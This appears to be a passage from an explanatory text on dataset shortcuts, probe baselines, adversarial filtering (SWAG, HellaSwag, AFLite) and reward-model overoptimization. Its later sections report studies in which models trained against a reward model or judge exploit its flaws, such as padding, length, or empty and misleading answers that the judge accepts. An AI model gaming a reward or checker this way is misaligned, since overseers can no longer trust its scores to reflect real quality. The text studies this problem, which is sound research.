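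A bag-of-words classifier that adds up one weight per word couldn't solve this dataset even if it saw both halves of the input. Each code word occurs once with each label, so the correct labels can't score higher on average than the wrong ones, and at least one combination must come out wrong or tied. To solve the dataset, a model has to treat the two words as a pair. A model that sees only half of the input and a model that only counts words would therefore both miss a shortcut that an ordinary network could learn quickly.

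Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 70.10 percent with the hypothesis alone and 88.28 percent with both sentences. When they gave the hypothesis-only version just the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy rose to 74.6 percent. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15 percent of the "hard" examples, which the hypothesis-only model had got wrong.

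One of these has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise that ends in "camera". The model predicted entailment without that noun and correctly predicted contradiction with it. In the second case, the most similar training examples included several in which a premise about a camera contradicted a hypothesis about crying. In most of those premises, the child was smiling at the camera.

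Feng and colleagues call the noun an artifact because it seems useless to a person. This is debatable, since someone who knows only that a scene involves a camera could sensibly guess that a child is posing rather than crying. Either way, a single noun was enough for examples that had seemed to require the whole premise. When a hypothesis-only model fails, that rules out only the patterns that model could find in the hypotheses.

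### Data filtered until a probe fails

Some dataset makers use a probe's failure as a rule of construction. They replace or delete items until the probe does little better than chance, a method called adversarial filtering. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, used it to make 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question has a caption and four possible endings. The correct ending usually comes from the real next caption, while a language model wrote a pool of 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. The researchers then repeated three steps:

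1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a filter on the training part to recognise the real endings. The filter combined several small models that used stylistic features, such as length, common words and how predictable the text was.
3. In the test part, replace wrong endings that the filter recognised easily with others from the pool that it found more convincing.

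The filter's accuracy fell from about 60 percent to near chance. On the finished dataset, a fastText classifier given only the endings scored 29.0 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best full-input model scored 59.2 percent and people scored 88 percent. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, because the filter used only stylistic features. One of their stronger models already scored about 43 percent from the endings alone.

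BERT appeared soon afterwards and nearly matched people on SWAG. To find out why, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) trained and tested BERT on reduced versions of the questions.

| What BERT received | Accuracy (%) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Captions and endings | 86.7 | 100% |
| Endings only | 74.8 | 81% |
| Endings only, words shuffled | 60.4 | 57% |

FastText and BERT were given the same endings, so the 29.0 percent reflected the limits of fastText, not of the information in the data. Even without the caption or word order, BERT did slightly better than the previous year's best full-input model.

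The model that generated the wrong endings mattered as much as the filter. When Zellers and colleagues filtered SWAG's machine-written endings again with BERT, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75 percent, because nearly all the candidates differed noticeably from human writing. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30 percent. They therefore built a new benchmark, HellaSwag, using GPT to generate the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. People scored 95.6 percent on it and BERT scored 47.3 percent.

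The HellaSwag paper estimated from the trend at the time that reaching human accuracy would take a billion GPU-hours of pretraining unless algorithms improved. By 2022, Schwartz and Stanovsky listed a model that scored 93 percent. The classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained in 2025 scored 87 percent on HellaSwag from the endings alone. Some of the items may have been in its underlying model's pretraining data, but the likelier explanation is that filtering against BERT left patterns that stronger models could detect but BERT and weaker models could not.

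*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studies AFLite, a method that takes less work and deletes items without writing new ones. A trained network first turns each example into a list of numbers, called features. Many simple classifiers then learn from random parts of the data and predict the labels of the rest. AFLite deletes the examples these classifiers most often get right, then repeats the process on what remains. The table shows accuracy on SNLI after filtering with features from three networks, ordered from weakest to strongest.

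| Who answers | No filtering (%) | Network with GloVe word vectors (%) | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, full input | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The same kind of model seems to outperform people on the original data and to trail them by 15 points after the strongest filtering. Neither result is a neutral measure of its ability. AFLite uses features from networks that have read both sentences, so it can delete examples that a network understands along with those it solves by a shortcut. People's accuracy also fell by ten points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove examples that are simply easy.

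The filtering did remove some real shortcuts. On HANS, the test with high word overlap, a model trained on 182,000 filtered examples did better on pairs that were not entailed than one trained on all 550,000. Its accuracy was 94.1 percent versus 88.4 in one category, 46.3 versus 28.2 in another, and 38.5 versus 21.7 in the third. On seven other test categories from outside SNLI, the two models were within three points of each other.

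Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran AFLite with features from 18 models. Stronger filters lowered nearly every model's score. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45 percent on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80 and 90 before filtering. But the ranking of models varied with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly when it shared its pretrained network with the filter. Annotators had also disagreed on an unusually high share of the remaining items, so part of the difficulty may come from doubtful labels.

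### What changes when a system trains against the signal?

All these scores describe examples that existed before the test. A reward model or judge also has to score new outputs from a system in training, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common. Suppose a certain kind of padding appears in one of every 1,000 preference pairs, always in only one of the two responses, and the labels always favour that response. A probe that learned this rule would be only 0.05 percentage points more accurate than guessing, which nobody would notice. But a chatbot trained with a reward model that has learned the rule could add the padding to every answer.

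Length had this kind of effect in experiments by Singhal and colleagues. On WebGPT, picking the longer answer beat guessing by less than six points, yet longer answers accounted for most of the rise in reward during training. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes the general problem, in which training amplifies a reward model's errors until a high reward no longer indicates a better answer.

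*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised a chatbot's responses against a proxy and checked them with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

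They described the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's outputs have moved from those of its starting version. For best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning, the formulas were

R = d(α − βd)  and  R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early benefit of optimisation and β the growing damage, and both depend on the proxy's size and training data. With best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

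Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, each additional point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each point gained on the proxy is worth half a point of real improvement. The benefit shrinks but never turns into a loss, so the observed fall must have another cause. A likely one is that the optimised responses no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on.

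Tests on existing data had some value in this study, since Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs withstood optimisation equally well, whatever their size. But the loss doesn't show which flaw the chatbot will exploit. The gold score was also a model's judgement, so its fall may not match how people would have rated the answers.

Recent work finds the same basic pattern. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built on models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new formula that accounts for the amount of preference data and explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports two reasoning tasks on which training accuracy rose sharply while test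 accuracy stagnated or fluctuated.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether measurements made before training can predict what a system will exploit. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, and the only reward was the verdict of a judge that compared each answer with a reference. Before training, they listed 14 patterns of empty or misleading answers and measured how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure.

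The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. On the 24 core runs, exposure separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUC of 0.974. The judge's ordinary accuracy had an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing. In one comparison on hard problems, a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while a related judge with 93.3 percent accuracy was exploited in only one.

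Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal these flaws because the answers that trigger them are rare in normal output. The untrained model produced only 19 of them in 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in an earlier round of training. In control runs without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The study shows that an accurate judge can be exploitable, but not how often exploitation would arise naturally. The result for ordinary accuracy also comes from only four judges.

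Even exposure predicted only the first flaw that the model exploited. In several runs, another pattern later replaced it, usually one that the judge accepted more readily. A test before training therefore can't replace tests on outputs collected during training.

### Which claims does each result support?

The table sets out what each kind of result establishes and how researchers could test the claims it leaves open.

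| Result | Supported claim | Claim still open | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrained probe scores well above chance | The reduced input predicts labels in this dataset | A full-input model relies on the same cues | Swap the context, or edit it so that the correct label changes, and check the trained model's answers |
| A retrained probe scores well above chance | The reduced input predicts labels in this dataset | The predictive feature is illegitimate | Change only that feature and ask people whether the label should change |
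| A trained model keeps its answer when an edit reverses the correct label | The model neglects the context on these items | A model of this kind cannot learn the task | Train it on data where the cue no longer predicts the label, then use new edited pairs |
| A trained model changes its answer correctly after an edit | The model uses the context | The model understands how the parts relate | Use pairs on which word overlap and similar shortcuts give the wrong answer |
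| A retrained probe scores at chance | This probe found no usable pattern in the reduced input | The reduced input contains no pattern | Train stronger probes on more examples |
| Strong probes score at chance on each part separately | Each part alone reveals little about the label | The full input contains no shortcut | Train small models on the full input, and test full-input models on edited pairs |
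| A filter fails on the data that remain after filtering | The data hide their patterns from this filter | The data require the intended skill | Train a stronger probe from another model family, and have new annotators label the remaining items |
| Surface features predict little of the reward on existing outputs | Those features explain little of the reward on these outputs | The reward remains sound during training | Collect outputs at several stages of training, have people label them, and retrain the probes on this fresh data |
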